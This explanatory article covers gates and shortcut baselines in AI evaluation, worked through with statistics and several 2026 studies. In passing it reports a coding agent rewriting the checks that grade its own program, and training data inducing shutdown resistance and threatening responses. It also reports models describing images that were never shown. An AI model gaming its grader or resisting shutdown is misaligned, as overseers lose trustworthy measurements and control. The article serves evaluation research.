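# Behavioural and shortcut gates in AI evaluation

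## What behavioural and shortcut gates are

In AI evaluation, a gate is a rule that decides whether a model's score may count as evidence of the ability or behaviour a test targets. The evaluator sets the rule before seeing the results. Suppose a test has 400 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 0.25, and the correct answer is A in 120 of them. A model that always answers A scores 0.30. A random guesser would get 120 or more right only a little over 1% of the time, so an evaluator using a routine significance test against chance would wrongly conclude that the model has some knowledge of the subject.

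The position of the correct answer is a surface cue here, which is a feature such as length, position, wording or format that predicts the right answer but isn't what the test targets. Always answering A is a shortcut, a way of getting the right answer or a passing grade without using the ability being tested. A test can contain a surface cue that no model exploits, and some shortcuts don't need one, as when a coding agent rewrites the checks that grade its own program. The shortcut baseline is the score a model can get from the cue alone, which is 0.30 in the example. A model that scores 0.34 on this test is 0.09 above chance but only 0.04 above the shortcut baseline.

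A behavioural gate admits a result only if the target behaviour appears clearly above its floor, which is the rate at which it appears without the training or condition under study, together with that rate's margin of error. A shortcut gate rejects a result if a surface cue could account for it. Suppose a researcher wants to explain why a model agrees with its users' mistakes. To pass the behavioural gate, she first has to show that the model does this often enough to need explaining. She then has to pass the shortcut gate by ruling out that the model merely favours the second option, which is where her test happened to put the user's opinion.

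Evaluators set both gates for a particular base, which is usually one test set. Always answering A scores only 0.25 on a second test whose correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions, so a score of 0.30 may be meaningful there even though it wasn't on the first test. When the claim is about the effect of training, the base is one starting model on one test. If a developer trains a model to admit ignorance and it then does so on 40% of unanswerable questions, the effect is large if the rate before training was 5%, but almost nothing if it was 38%.

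Published studies use various names for such rules. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) has "validity gates" and excludes them from the average, so a strong score elsewhere cannot make up for a failed gate. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) use the term "prerequisite checks" in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, reports a "behavioral gate". Researchers who build language datasets mostly say "baseline".

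### From a horse to hidden sentences

The problem is older than computers. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to read, count and do sums, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. Shown numerals on cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials of the first kind and 8% of 49 trials of the second. He was reacting to a slight, involuntary jerk of the questioner's head when the taps reached the right number. In 2018, machine-learning researchers found a similar problem in natural language inference, a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts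 in Natural Language Inference Data*, hid the premise and found that a simple text classifier still labelled 67% of SNLI, a standard dataset, correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label is right 34% of the time. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, repeated the test on ten datasets, clearly beat the most common label on six of them, and asked that future dataset reports include the check. It is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains a hypothesis-only model, and evaluators of current models do much the same when they withhold the question from a multiple-choice item.

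The cues in SNLI came from the crowd workers who wrote its hypotheses. They were shown a premise and had to invent one hypothesis for each label, and they found quick ways to do it. Gururangan and colleagues found that words like "nobody" and "never" signalled contradictions, and that an added purpose ("to catch a stick") signalled the neutral class. Length was also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (roughly, words) were neutral.

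The accuracy a classifier can reach from one sentence of a pair varies widely between datasets, which is the main reason a gate set for one dataset does not carry over to another. On SNLI, the classifier that Poliak and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone scored 69.0%, about double the 34.3% from always guessing the most common label. On SPR, a dataset about the roles that people and things play in a sentence, it scored 86.6% against 65.4%, which also beat the best reported result for a system that used both sentences (80.6%). On DPR, which tests what a pronoun refers to, it scored 50.0%, the same as guessing the most common label. DPR's construction had looked the most favourable to a one-sentence model, because each hypothesis repeats nearly the whole premise, so inspection would have been a poor way to find the cue. A system with 75% accuracy would be below the hypothesis-only score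 on SPR, 6 points above it on SNLI and 25 points above it on DPR.

Recent work shows the same dependence. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines the data that researchers use to grade written explanations of what units inside a language model respond to. Using decision rules registered in advance, the study found that answers could be predicted from position in a sample built from GPT-2, but found no such leak in one built from Gemma. The size of a behaviour also differs between models. *What Would Falsify It?* applies its behavioural gate to four models and reports each result separately. Llama-3.2-1B passed all five of the gate's criteria, yet a cue shifted its answers by 29.7 percentage points, compared with 63.8 points for the larger 3B model. Averaging the two figures would hide this difference.

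### The verdicts

With both gates in place, a result on a given base can come out in four ways.

| What the evaluator finds on this base | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is absent, and the base could have shown it | Fail |
| The base cannot show the behaviour at all | Not testable |
| The behaviour is present, but a cue could account for it | Reject |
| The behaviour is present, and no cue the evaluator checked accounts for it | Accept, for this base only |

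"Not testable" cases are easily miscounted under one of the other headings, and Pfungst's work with the horse Hans shows how this can distort a result. To find out whether Hans needed to see the questioner, Pfungst and the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, fitted him with small blinders and ran 108 trials. Hans got 24% right in the 25 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and 82% right in the 44 where he certainly could. The other 39 were undecided because he kept straining to look round the blinders, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted the undecided trials as unseen, which raises the score without sight to about 53% and makes it look as though Hans could manage well enough without watching anyone. With larger blinders, only 11 of 102 trials were undecided, and Hans got 6% right when he could not see the questioner and 89% when he could.

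Mancoridis and Hitzig measure whether a model, asked to judge its own output, applies the same concept it used to produce that output. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then has to solve it. In a puzzle about which of three books is leftmost on a shelf, the options already name all three books, so "none of the above" can't be right. They leave such items unscored, and this gate removed 25% of the items that reached it. Another gate removes cases in which a model refuses to write the deliberately flawed explanation that a test calls for (about 8%). Neither outcome shows whether the model applies its concepts consistently, so scoring either as a failure would be a mistake.

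Leaving items out has drawbacks, though. Mancoridis and Hitzig also drop multiple-choice items that the model got wrong in their original form, and they warn that their gates together may remove harder questions and leave different models with different sets of questions. They therefore interpret their results as consistency on the eligible items only.

"Reject" and "fail" are also easy to confuse. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) examines claims that features taken from language models predict recorded brain activity. Its first gate requires the real model's prediction to beat both a set of nuisance variables and the best of several demanding controls. No row in the study's decision table passed. The right verdict is "reject" rather than "fail" because predictive signal did exist, but nuisance variables or controls could explain it.

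### How gates go wrong

A false acceptance occurs when a gate passes a result that a shortcut produced, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects a sound one. A 2018 study of SNLI by Gururangan and colleagues shows how hard it is to avoid both. They split the test set into Easy items, which their classifier labelled correctly without seeing the premise, and Hard items, which it got wrong. The best of the three full systems they tested scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on Easy items and 72.7% on Hard ones. Taking the 86.5% at face value would have been too generous, but rejecting the whole result would also have been wrong, because the system solved nearly three quarters of the Hard items.

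Keeping only the Hard items also has problems. Some Easy items involve real inference (a dog is an animal, even if "animal" is also a giveaway word), and a system may have solved them properly, so the presence of a cue does not prove that the system used it. Deleting items can also create new cues. If an evaluator removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will then indicate that the label is one of the other two.

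A weakness of behavioural gates is that a model may pass them by using a shortcut. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 tasks from cognitive psychology and compared the results with human data. It set a minimal-performance gate for each task, such as accuracy above chance on the easy trials, and then checked whether the differences between models and people persisted among the models that passed.

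The gate sometimes works as intended. In a word-recognition task, people often "recognise" words they never studied but that are related to ones they did. The models seemed much less prone to this, with an effect .293 smaller than in people. Among the 21 models that could tell studied words from unstudied ones at all, the gap shrank to .058 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, so much of the apparent difference probably came from models that were not really doing the task. However, the gate sets a low bar. In the n-back task, where the model reports whether the current letter matches the one two steps earlier, 32 models passed the gate, but 19 of them had a balanced accuracy below .60, where chance is .50.

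The Stroop task shows the problem more clearly. The model must name a colour label and ignore an accompanying colour word. The two agree on congruent trials, and a model passes the gate if its accuracy on those trials is above chance, as 51 of the 54 models did. But a model that ignores its instructions and reads out the word will get every congruent trial right. The models seem to do something like this. Across all 54, accuracy fell from .926 on congruent trials to .555 on incongruent ones, where label and word differ, and the models answered with the word itself 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The flanker task, in which the model must report the direction of a central arrow and ignore its neighbours, has the same weakness, because all the arrows point the same way on congruent trials. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass these gates by reading the words or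 the flankers, and write that the gates "do not establish comprehension".

Over the full panel, conflicting neighbours in the flanker task raised the models' error rate by .065 more than they raised people's, a difference that could be zero. Among the 18 models that passed the gate, the difference was .319. Part of that increase is expected, because models that guess show no interference and removing them raises the average. But a model that copies the neighbouring arrows also passes the gate and would show as much interference as the task allows, so copying could also explain the increase. A gate on incongruent trials would exclude models that copy, since copying gives the wrong answer there. However, interference is the rise in errors on those same trials, so such a gate would select models by the outcome the experiment was meant to measure.

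## Setting the threshold for each test set and each model

Suppose a model takes two multiple-choice tests, one in biology and one in law, each with 400 questions and four options per question. It scores 0.42 on both. In biology, always choosing the longest option is right 100 times, so the shortcut baseline is 0.25. In law, the same trick is right 160 times, so the baseline is 0.40. To find out whether the model beat the trick by more than luck, the evaluator divides the excess by the typical random variation (the standard error) of a score at the baseline:

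z = (s − b) / √(b(1 − b) / n)

Here s is the score, b is the baseline and n is the number of questions. For biology z is about 7.9, and for law it is about 0.8. A common cut-off is 1.645. A model whose true accuracy equals the baseline would exceed it about 5% of the time. The same score therefore passes the gate for biology but fails it for law.

### From a cue to a rule

The evaluator first names the cue, here the length of the options, and then measures the score that answering by that cue alone would get on each test. For length, she can do this by counting. Other cues take more work. Some depend on the model as well as the test, since one model may favour option A and another option D. In tests that change one word at a time, the baseline is how often a harmless paraphrase changes the answer. If she can think of several cues, she should use the one with the highest baseline. Always choosing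 option C might score only 0.26 in law, and the 0.42 would pass a gate based on that cue.

She then chooses a margin, which is the smallest excess she would care about. She needs one because, with enough questions, any excess becomes statistically significant. With 40,000 law questions, a score of 0.41 would give a z of about 4, although one extra right answer in a hundred is very little evidence of legal knowledge. No formula gives the margin. It depends on how the result will be used, and in this example she requires an excess of at least 0.05.

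The number of questions comes next. For a model with true score s to pass the significance test 80% of the time, she needs roughly

n = [(1.645√(b(1 − b)) + 0.84√(s(1 − s))) / (s − b)]²

Detecting a true excess of 0.10 takes about 125 questions in biology and 150 in law. Detecting a true excess of 0.02 in law takes about 3,700, so the 400-question test was too short to show whether 0.42 beats 0.40. With a margin of 0.05, a model whose true excess is exactly 0.05 will score below the margin about half the time, however long the test is, so the margin should be well below the excess she expects from a competent model.

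She writes down the cue, the baseline, the margin, the cut-off and the number of questions before she sees any scores. Otherwise she could switch to the option C baseline after the law result came in, and every step would still look reasonable.

The rule should also state which part of the claim to drop after a failure. Here the law score no longer counts as evidence of legal knowledge, but the biology result stands. The model may still know some law, since the 95% interval for its law score runs from about 0.37 to 0.47 and its true excess could be as large as 0.07.

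Finally, she checks how much the verdict depends on the threshold. With a margin of 0.05, the model passes for any baseline up to 0.37. The biology baseline is 0.25, so it would have to rise a lot to change the verdict. The law baseline would only have to fall from 0.40 to 0.37, so a slightly different selection of law questions might well have produced a pass.

### Comparing scores on the same questions

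A baseline is often a measured score rather than a simple count. Suppose a classifier that sees only the four options gets 160 of the 400 law questions right, and a model that sees both the question and the options gets 180 right. The formula above treats 0.40 as exact, but the classifier's score is partly luck too. Treating the two scores as separate samples allows for this and gives a z of about 1.4, which fails. But this method ignores that both systems answered the same questions, some of which are easier than others.

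A paired comparison (McNemar's test) uses only the questions on which the two systems differ. If m is the number that only the model gets right and c is the number that only the classifier gets right, then

z = (m − c) / √(m + c)

Suppose the model answers 180 questions correctly and the classifier answers 160. If the model alone is right on 40 questions and the classifier alone on 20, z is about 2.6 and the model passes. If those counts are 110 and 90, z is about 1.4 and the model fails. The first comparison is more precise because the two systems agree on most questions, so the difference between their scores varies less by chance.

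The paired test's precision can favour a model that relies on the same shortcut as the classifier. In the 40-and-20 case, the model is right on 140 of the 160 questions that the classifier can solve, but on only 40 of the other 240. That is 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably relies on whatever the classifier found in the options. In the 110-and-90 case, the model fails the paired test even though it gets 46% of those other 240 questions right, which is far above guessing and much better evidence that it knows some law.

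Comparing totals shows whether a cue could account for the whole score, while looking at the questions where the cue fails gives a better idea of whether the model relied on it. An evaluator can include both calculations in her rule, as long as she decides beforehand what to do when they disagree. I would not treat either as proof, because the remaining questions may contain another cue that the classifier missed.

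### Looking for cues one word at a time

An evaluator can check whether each simple feature of a dataset, such as each word, predicts the label, rather than having to think of the cue herself. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that all such correlations are spurious in complex language-understanding tasks, because the surrounding words can reverse what any single word suggests. They call a task a competency problem if no feature on its own carries information about the label. In such a task with three labels, each label should appear on a third of the items that contain any given word.

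Their test measures how far a word departs from this:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of items containing the word, p is the share of those items with a particular label, and p₀ is one divided by the number of labels. The calculation is the same as before, except that it uses p in place of a model's score.

Suppose the word "sleeping" occurs in 90 items and 45 of them are contradictions. Then z is about 3.4, which would be convincing if this were the only word tested. But a dataset with 10,000 different words and three labels needs 30,000 tests, and a 5% cut-off would flag about 1,500 of them by chance. Keeping the risk of any false alarm to 1% requires a z of about 5, so "sleeping" is not flagged. A much more common word that appears in 10,000 items, 36% of them contradictions, has a z of 5.7 and is flagged, although it barely changes the odds of a contradiction.

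Large datasets look worse on the test than small ones because random variation shrinks as a dataset grows, while the effect of item writers' habits does not. Gardner and colleagues show mathematically that, with human bias present, realistic datasets diverge further from competency problems as they get larger. They also find that models pick up these milder biases, so evaluators can't dismiss them as harmless.

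The test is good for finding cues, but a high z doesn't give her a shortcut baseline. In a dataset of 500,000 items, the more common word above would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the accuracy of someone who otherwise guessed. To get the baseline, she has to measure how much the cues together raise accuracy, for instance by training a classifier on them.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argued in 2022 that balancing a dataset until no word predicts a label can never remove every cue. Suppose a set of film reviews contains equal numbers with the phrases "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". Each of the three words appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so every z is zero, yet the combination of words always determines the label. Balancing the pairs would still leave predictive combinations of three, and so on. Balancing whole reviews would make each one appear equally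 often with each label, so even a perfect reader could only guess.

In that example, the word pair also expresses the review's meaning, so nobody would want to remove it. Statistics alone can't distinguish a cue from a sentence's content, so the evaluator has to decide which features a competent reader should be able to do without. Her gate covers only those features.

### Floors for trained models

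For a claim about the effect of training, the threshold starts from the floor instead. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, set floors of this kind for a very large search for small training datasets that read like ordinary material but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way, such as by making it answer as though it lived in the nineteenth century. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on about 150 examples at a time and tested it for the behaviour on 75 to 96 prompts. Another language model acted as judge and scored each response 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, and the average of these is the elicitation score.

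The floor is the upper end of a 95% bootstrap interval for the untuned model's average judge score. That score is averaged over four responses per prompt, and the interval comes from recalculating it 2,000 times, each time on a random redraw of the prompts and of the responses to each prompt. A dataset counts as eliciting the behaviour only if the trained model scores above the floor set by its untuned version under the same judge.

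Each model needs its own floor because models score differently before tuning. Scores also vary by behaviour within a single model. Untuned Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.102 for encouraging drunk driving and below 0.06 for every other behaviour. When Ye and colleagues tried their datasets on five other models, they compared each trained model with its own untuned version, and 72% of the datasets exceeded the floor on all five.

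Each judge needs its own floor because two judges can apply the same scoring instructions differently. Ye and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B during the search and Claude Opus 4.8 afterwards. The two gave the same label to at least 91% of the untuned model's responses for every behaviour, but when the average is only a few hundredths, a few disagreements can move the floor noticeably. Of 7,538 datasets that cleared Gemma's floor and went on to the second judge, 511 failed to clear Claude's.

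Untuned Qwen3-1.7B scored zero on every response for threatening the user and for the nineteenth-century persona. Resampling those scores always gives a floor of zero, which a single ambiguous response after training would clear. Ye and colleagues therefore also require at least three responses to score above zero, and this removed 27–28% of the candidates for those two behaviours.

Three occurrences is a sensible threshold. If a behaviour is absent from all of the untuned model's responses, its true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of responses. A model with that rate, giving one response per prompt, would have a more than 50% chance of showing the behaviour at least once, but only about a 4% chance of showing it three or more times.

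The floor is less strict than it looks for other behaviours as well. The untuned model's average is based on four responses per prompt and the trained model's on one, so the trained score is noisier, and the interval doesn't account for this. If all the noise came from the responses rather than the choice of prompts, a dataset with no effect would clear the floor about one time in five. The true rate is probably lower, because the prompts vary too and both models answer the same ones.

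Ye and colleagues later found that models trained on ordinary data already score above the floor for some behaviours. For a follow-up release, they trained 40 models on random draws of 150 examples from Tulu 3, a public collection of ordinary training data. A model trained on the dataset being tested now also has to exceed the average score of those 40 models by more than three standard deviations. The comparison with the untuned model shows only whether behaviour changed, so this second comparison is needed to show whether the dataset changed it more than ordinary data would.

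Even the stricter rule leaves some doubt. When Ye and colleagues checked a sample of their datasets for unintended effects, 71% induced resistance to being shut down, whatever behaviour the search had aimed for. They suspect that training makes the small model more willing to engage with prompts about shutdown, which the untuned version often answers with a disclaimer. If most datasets in the collection have this effect, clearing the floor is weak evidence that any one of them is special. The rate among datasets built for other purposes would be a better floor for testing that.

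### Constant guesses and wide searches

Some gates are set too low because nobody has checked what a method that ignores its input would score. Suppose a researcher tries to read the native languages of 200 historical figures from a language model's internal activations. Her gate requires 80% accuracy, and her method reaches 88%. If 170 of the figures were native French speakers, answering "French" every time scores 85% and also passes the gate. Her method beats that baseline by 3 points, with a z of about 1.2.

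The same 80% threshold might be much too strict for birthplaces, where always guessing the same city would rarely be right and even 30% would be impressive. She has to work out the best constant guess separately for each kind of fact.

Trying many methods creates a similar problem. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 ways of reading the activations on a 400-item test where guessing scores 0.25, and none of them works. With a 5% cut-off, about 50 will pass anyway, and the best will score around 0.32. If she reports only the best one, she can't fairly compare it with a single random guesser. She should compare it with a null that includes the whole search. To build one, she shuffles the correct answers so that there is nothing to find, reruns the search, records the best score, and repeats this many times. The threshold is the score that only 5% of these best scores exceed. For 1,000 independent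 attempts this is about 0.34, compared with 0.29 for a single attempt.

*A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* applies a correction of this kind to one of its searches, based on the largest value across all the candidates. Ye and colleagues searched far more widely, with one of their four methods alone training models on about 190,000 datasets. Selecting winners from so many favours datasets that scored well by chance or because of quirks in the first judge.

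Using Claude as a second judge helps with the first judge's quirks, because the search never used Claude. It does less to correct for luck, because Claude scored the existing responses, which still reflected any lucky training runs. When Ye and colleagues ran new training on 540 datasets from the follow-up release, 75% cleared the untuned model's floor again and 66% passed the stricter rule. Those that failed mostly had low scores to begin with. A new training run for every winner would therefore be a better gate than rescoring the old responses, though it would cost more.

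### Thresholds from controls and thresholds from judgement

An evaluator can set thresholds using cases where she already knows the right verdict. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* does this for small T5 language models that translate sentences into logical forms. The protocol tests whether such a model keeps an internal record of who did what to whom and uses that record to produce its answers.

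The thresholds are meant to distinguish three kinds of control model that the study builds. Fully trained models should use the record. Models whose output half receives only a weakened signal from the input half should contain the record but not use it properly. Models trained on scrambled answers, or on too few examples, should not contain it.

| What the study measures | Threshold | Controls behind it |
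|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading a word's role from the activations | 0.914 | Models with a known verdict |
| That accuracy minus the accuracy in reading position | −0.086 | Surface, filler and predicate controls |
| Effect of transferring the role signal, minus the strongest control's effect | 0.245 | Models that use the record, against models that only contain it |
| Share of altered activations that still look natural | 0.60 | Realism controls |
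| Share of items on which the effect appears as predicted | 0.50 | Item-linkage controls |
| Share of the required evidence that is available | 0.80 | Held-out controls |
| Lead of the best-supported verdict over the next | 0.10 | Held-out controls |

The top three rows feed into a weighted score, and the other four are gates. A failed gate removes a specific part of the claim. If the record is readable but the evidence that the model uses it is too weak, the verdict drops from "causal use" to "present only". If a required gate fails, the verdict is "undetermined".

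Control data can still produce odd thresholds. The threshold in the second row is below zero, so a model can count as having a readable record of roles even when position is slightly easier to read than role. The study calibrated the rule for role records on only three controls, and the rule gave the right verdict on five of six others. The table lists held-out controls as the source of the last two thresholds, and the study also tests the finished rule on held-out controls, so that test may not be fully independent.

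The main verdict nevertheless looks robust. The study tried 729 combinations of settings and kept the 487 in which every calibration control still received its intended verdict. In all 487, the normally trained model was judged to use its record of roles. Its transfer effect also exceeds that of the strongest control by 0.337, with a 95% interval from 0.301 to 0.371, which is entirely above the required 0.245.

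A separate set of 41 cases with known answers gives a rough idea of the error rates. In 34 of these cases, the model did not use the record. A simple rule that assumes the model uses any readable record wrongly accepted 13 of the 34, a rule based on interventions without gates accepted 7, and the full procedure accepted 1. The full procedure also kept all 7 genuine cases and withheld judgement on 6 of the 41. With so few cases, its true false-acceptance rate could be as high as about 15%, and it could be missing as many as 40% of genuine cases.

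The study also tested its thresholds on T5-base, a larger model, both unchanged and after recalibrating them on controls made from that model. The original and recalibrated thresholds gave the same verdict on each of the 45 control runs. A threshold can therefore work unchanged on another model, but the evaluator can only find this out by recalibrating it.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) sets its thresholds by judgement. It rates how well engineered a released AI agent is, from 0 to 7 "stripes". Although it doesn't deal with shortcuts, it shows what can happen when nothing anchors a gate. Language-model judges rate 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, and a weighted average of the ratings determines how many stripes the agent gets. Gates can then cap that number. An agent gets no stripes if a basic capability rates below 1, and at most one if a safety capability, such as stopping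 runaway loops, rates below 2.

Naik and colleagues rated 30 public agent repositories this way, then varied the settings at random 2,000 times. Changing the weights, the credit for different kinds of evidence and the width of a stripe altered at most 1 of the 30 final ratings. When they also varied the gate thresholds and a rule about newer capabilities, a median of 10 ratings changed. Lowering the safety threshold from 2 to 1 alone changed 13.

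The weights matter so little because the gates override them. Most of the repositories earned two or three stripes on their weighted score, but the gates held 28 of the 30 at one or none. The safety threshold matters so much because it falls between ratings of 1 and 2, which make up 848 of the 964 ratings that the judges gave. If most agents had been rated either 0 or 3, the same change would have altered very little.

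*AgentStripes* also shows the risk of settling a rule late. Under an earlier version of its rules, 26 repositories had one stripe and 4 had two. After seeing those results, Naik and colleagues changed how the gates treat capabilities that the judges could not assess, along with some smaller rules. With the same ratings, 9 repositories then had no stripes, 20 had one and 1 had two. They disclose this and describe the 30 repositories as a development sample. The new treatment may well be better, since it reports a range when evidence is missing, but these repositories can no longer serve as an independent test of it.

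The 487 settings in the T5 study are those left after its controls excluded the other 242. Naik and colleagues have no agents whose correct rating they know, so they have no grounds for excluding any of the thresholds they tried. This difference makes it unfair to conclude simply that one study is robust and the other fragile. To get such grounds, Naik and colleagues propose attacking agents that the safety gate holds back and agents with the same weighted score that pass it, then checking whether the first group commits more violations. They would count a difference of 10 percentage points as the smallest that matters.

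## Tests that hide part of the input

A partial-input test hides the part of each item that a proper answer depends on and measures how well a model answers from the rest. An evaluator might show the four options of an exam item without the question, or ask about an X-ray without supplying it. If the model still scores clearly above chance, something in the visible part predicts the answer. The model's score can then serve as the shortcut baseline for the full test.

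In the 2018 studies of sentence pairs, researchers trained a new classifier on only the visible part of the input, which measures how much a model could learn from patterns in the dataset. Most evaluators now prompt a model that is already trained, which measures what it can work out from patterns or from knowledge of the subject. The same benchmark can look sound under one method and badly flawed under the other.

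### A judges' exam without its questions

Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges publishes all its exam questions and their answers. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 of these questions to test whether deleting the ones one model can guess makes a test safe to use on other models. He ran the main study in August 2026 and extended it in November.

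Each item has four options, most of which are complete statements of law. One item asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one of the wrong ones is "perform various everyday transactions", which is not the Civil Code's wording. A reader who knows the code could choose between those two without seeing the question.

Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the options of each item eight times without the question, in a new random order each time. Ovcharov rejected the item if Haiku chose the right option five or more times. Because the options are shuffled, a model that always answers A would be right only a quarter of the time.

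A guesser has one way to be right and three ways to be wrong on each trial, so eight trials have 4⁸ = 65,536 equally likely outcomes. Five right answers can fall among the eight trials in 56 ways, and the other three trials can then go wrong in 3³ = 27 ways. Adding the cases with six, seven and eight right answers gives

P(5 or more) = (56 × 27 + 28 × 9 + 8 × 3 + 1) / 65,536 = 1,789 / 65,536 ≈ 0.027

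If no item's options held any clue, the gate would still reject about 327 of the 11,990 items by chance. It rejected 3,862, so luck explains less than a tenth of the rejections. Haiku was right on all eight trials for 1,419 items, whereas guessing would produce about 0.2 such items. The trials are not quite independent, because four options have only 24 orders and Haiku usually repeats its answer when an order comes up again, but this changes the figures very little.

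The rule gives much less protection against false acceptance. An item that Haiku gets right half the time without the question has a 64% chance of passing. A cut-off of four would reject more of these items, but also about 11% of clean ones.

The gate kept 8,128 items. With the questions hidden, Haiku scores 0.204 on them, below the 0.25 expected from guessing, so by the gate's measure the test is free of shortcuts. GPT-5.6, a much stronger model that was not used to select the items, scores 0.515 on them, also with the questions hidden.

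Haiku's low score helps explain this. It got 3,517 items wrong on all eight trials, about three times as many as random guessing would produce, so on many of them it must have favoured a particular wrong option. Those items pass the gate because of Haiku's errors about the law, which wouldn't stop a model with more accurate legal knowledge from answering them correctly.

The gate found real problems. Ovcharov gave 200 of the rejected items to twelve other models, and eleven of the models scored between 0.518 and 0.789 without seeing the questions. GPT-5.6 scored 0.789, which would put its score without the questions on the whole bank at about 0.60. Deleting a third of the items therefore lowered that score by only about 9 points.

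### Habit, content and memory

Ovcharov gave the other models each item once, in its published order, so a fondness for one position could raise their scores. To correct for this, he worked out what each model's habit would earn by itself:

habit = q_A·g_A + q_B·g_B + q_C·g_C + q_D·g_D

Here q is the share of the model's answers at each position, and g is the share of correct answers at that position. On the items that passed the gate, g is 0.290 for A, 0.245 for B, 0.241 for C and 0.223 for D. The excess is the model's score without the questions minus this habit score.

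| Model | Score without the question | Habit | Excess | Score with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.515 | 0.250 | +0.265 | 0.958 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.320 | 0.238 | +0.081 | 0.740 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.292 | 0.287 | +0.005 | 0.426 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.257 | 0.242 | +0.015 | 0.668 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.204 | 0.247 | −0.043 | 0.575 |

Almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's score comes from answering A on 92% of items, since A is correct on 29% of them. Its score is the third highest in the table, and with 8,000 items its lead over 0.25 is far too large to be luck, but comparing it with 0.25 overstates how much the model gets from the options. Sonnet favours D, which is correct least often, so the same comparison slightly understates how much it gets from them.

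Of the twelve models other than Haiku, only GPT-5.6 and Sonnet have an excess above 0.015. In November, Ovcharov tested five more models and found large excesses for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.240) and GPT-5.4 (0.105), while the other three were at or below 0.031.

A second method removes the effect of a model's habit of favouring certain positions without estimating it. Ovcharov took 400 of the items and placed the correct option at A, then B, then C, then D, keeping the wrong options in the same relative order. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the correct answer at A equals how often it picks A, and likewise for the other positions. Those four shares sum to one, so the four accuracies do too, even if the model strongly favours one position.

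Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 0.122 when the correct answer was at A to 0.650 when it was at D. Its average across the four positions was 0.357, above the 0.25 expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference and averaged 0.502. Amazon's Nova Pro, which Ovcharov included as a control, averaged 0.271, with a 95% interval (0.239 to 0.304) that includes 0.25. Shuffling the options would have corrected for Sonnet's position preference, but not for the information it gets from the options themselves.

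The strong models are doing more than matching quotations. Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option. These words appeared for 58% of correct options and 44% of wrong ones. A searcher who answered only when exactly one option turned up would be right on 12.8% of items. When Sonnet worked step by step, its score with the question rose from 0.738 to 0.805. Its score without the question rose from 0.343 to 0.388, which could be chance.

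Memory is harder to rule out because the bank and its answers had been public since July 2024. Ovcharov tested GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end in October 2023, and found an excess of only 0.012. But GPT-4o is also a weaker model, so the small excess could be due to either a lack of exposure or a lack of ability.

His other check is more informative. He hid one wrong option and asked the model to reproduce it. This tests memory well because the examiner made up the wording and nobody could derive it from the law. Gemini reproduced the option almost word for word on 8.6% of items and GPT-5.4 on 6.4%. With the question hidden, neither model did better on those items than on the rest, although the intervals are wide. If Gemini had memorised 8.6% of the bank and answered all of those items correctly instead of a quarter of them, its score would rise by about 0.065, well short of its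 excess of 0.240. Memory could account for more than this, because a model may remember a right answer without the wrong ones beside it. The check also left out GPT-5.6, which has the largest excess.

### Questions about missing images

Tests of visual understanding have the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six widely used image and video tests without the pictures, and didn't mention that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures. They also tended to describe pictures that did not exist. The models tested on a separate set of 200 questions did so confidently more than 60% of the time.

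That 70–80% includes correct answers that guessing would produce. MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test, has five options per question, so guessing scores about 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 66% with them, so it kept about two thirds of its accuracy. After subtracting 20 points from both scores, it kept about half. For Gemini-3-Pro, which scored 38% without images and 78% with them, the same correction leaves less than a third. The models still score above chance without the images, but the uncorrected ratio overstates how much of their accuracy they keep, especially on tests with few options.

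The wording of the instructions can also change the baseline. GPT-5.1 did worse on three of the tests when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. An evaluator who measures the baseline with such a prompt may set it too low. This doesn't seem to happen on the Ukrainian exam, where Ovcharov's usual prompt told models that the question was hidden. When he just told them to choose an option, GPT-5.6 scored 0.463, its lowest result across the five wordings he tried, compared with 0.524 under the usual prompt.

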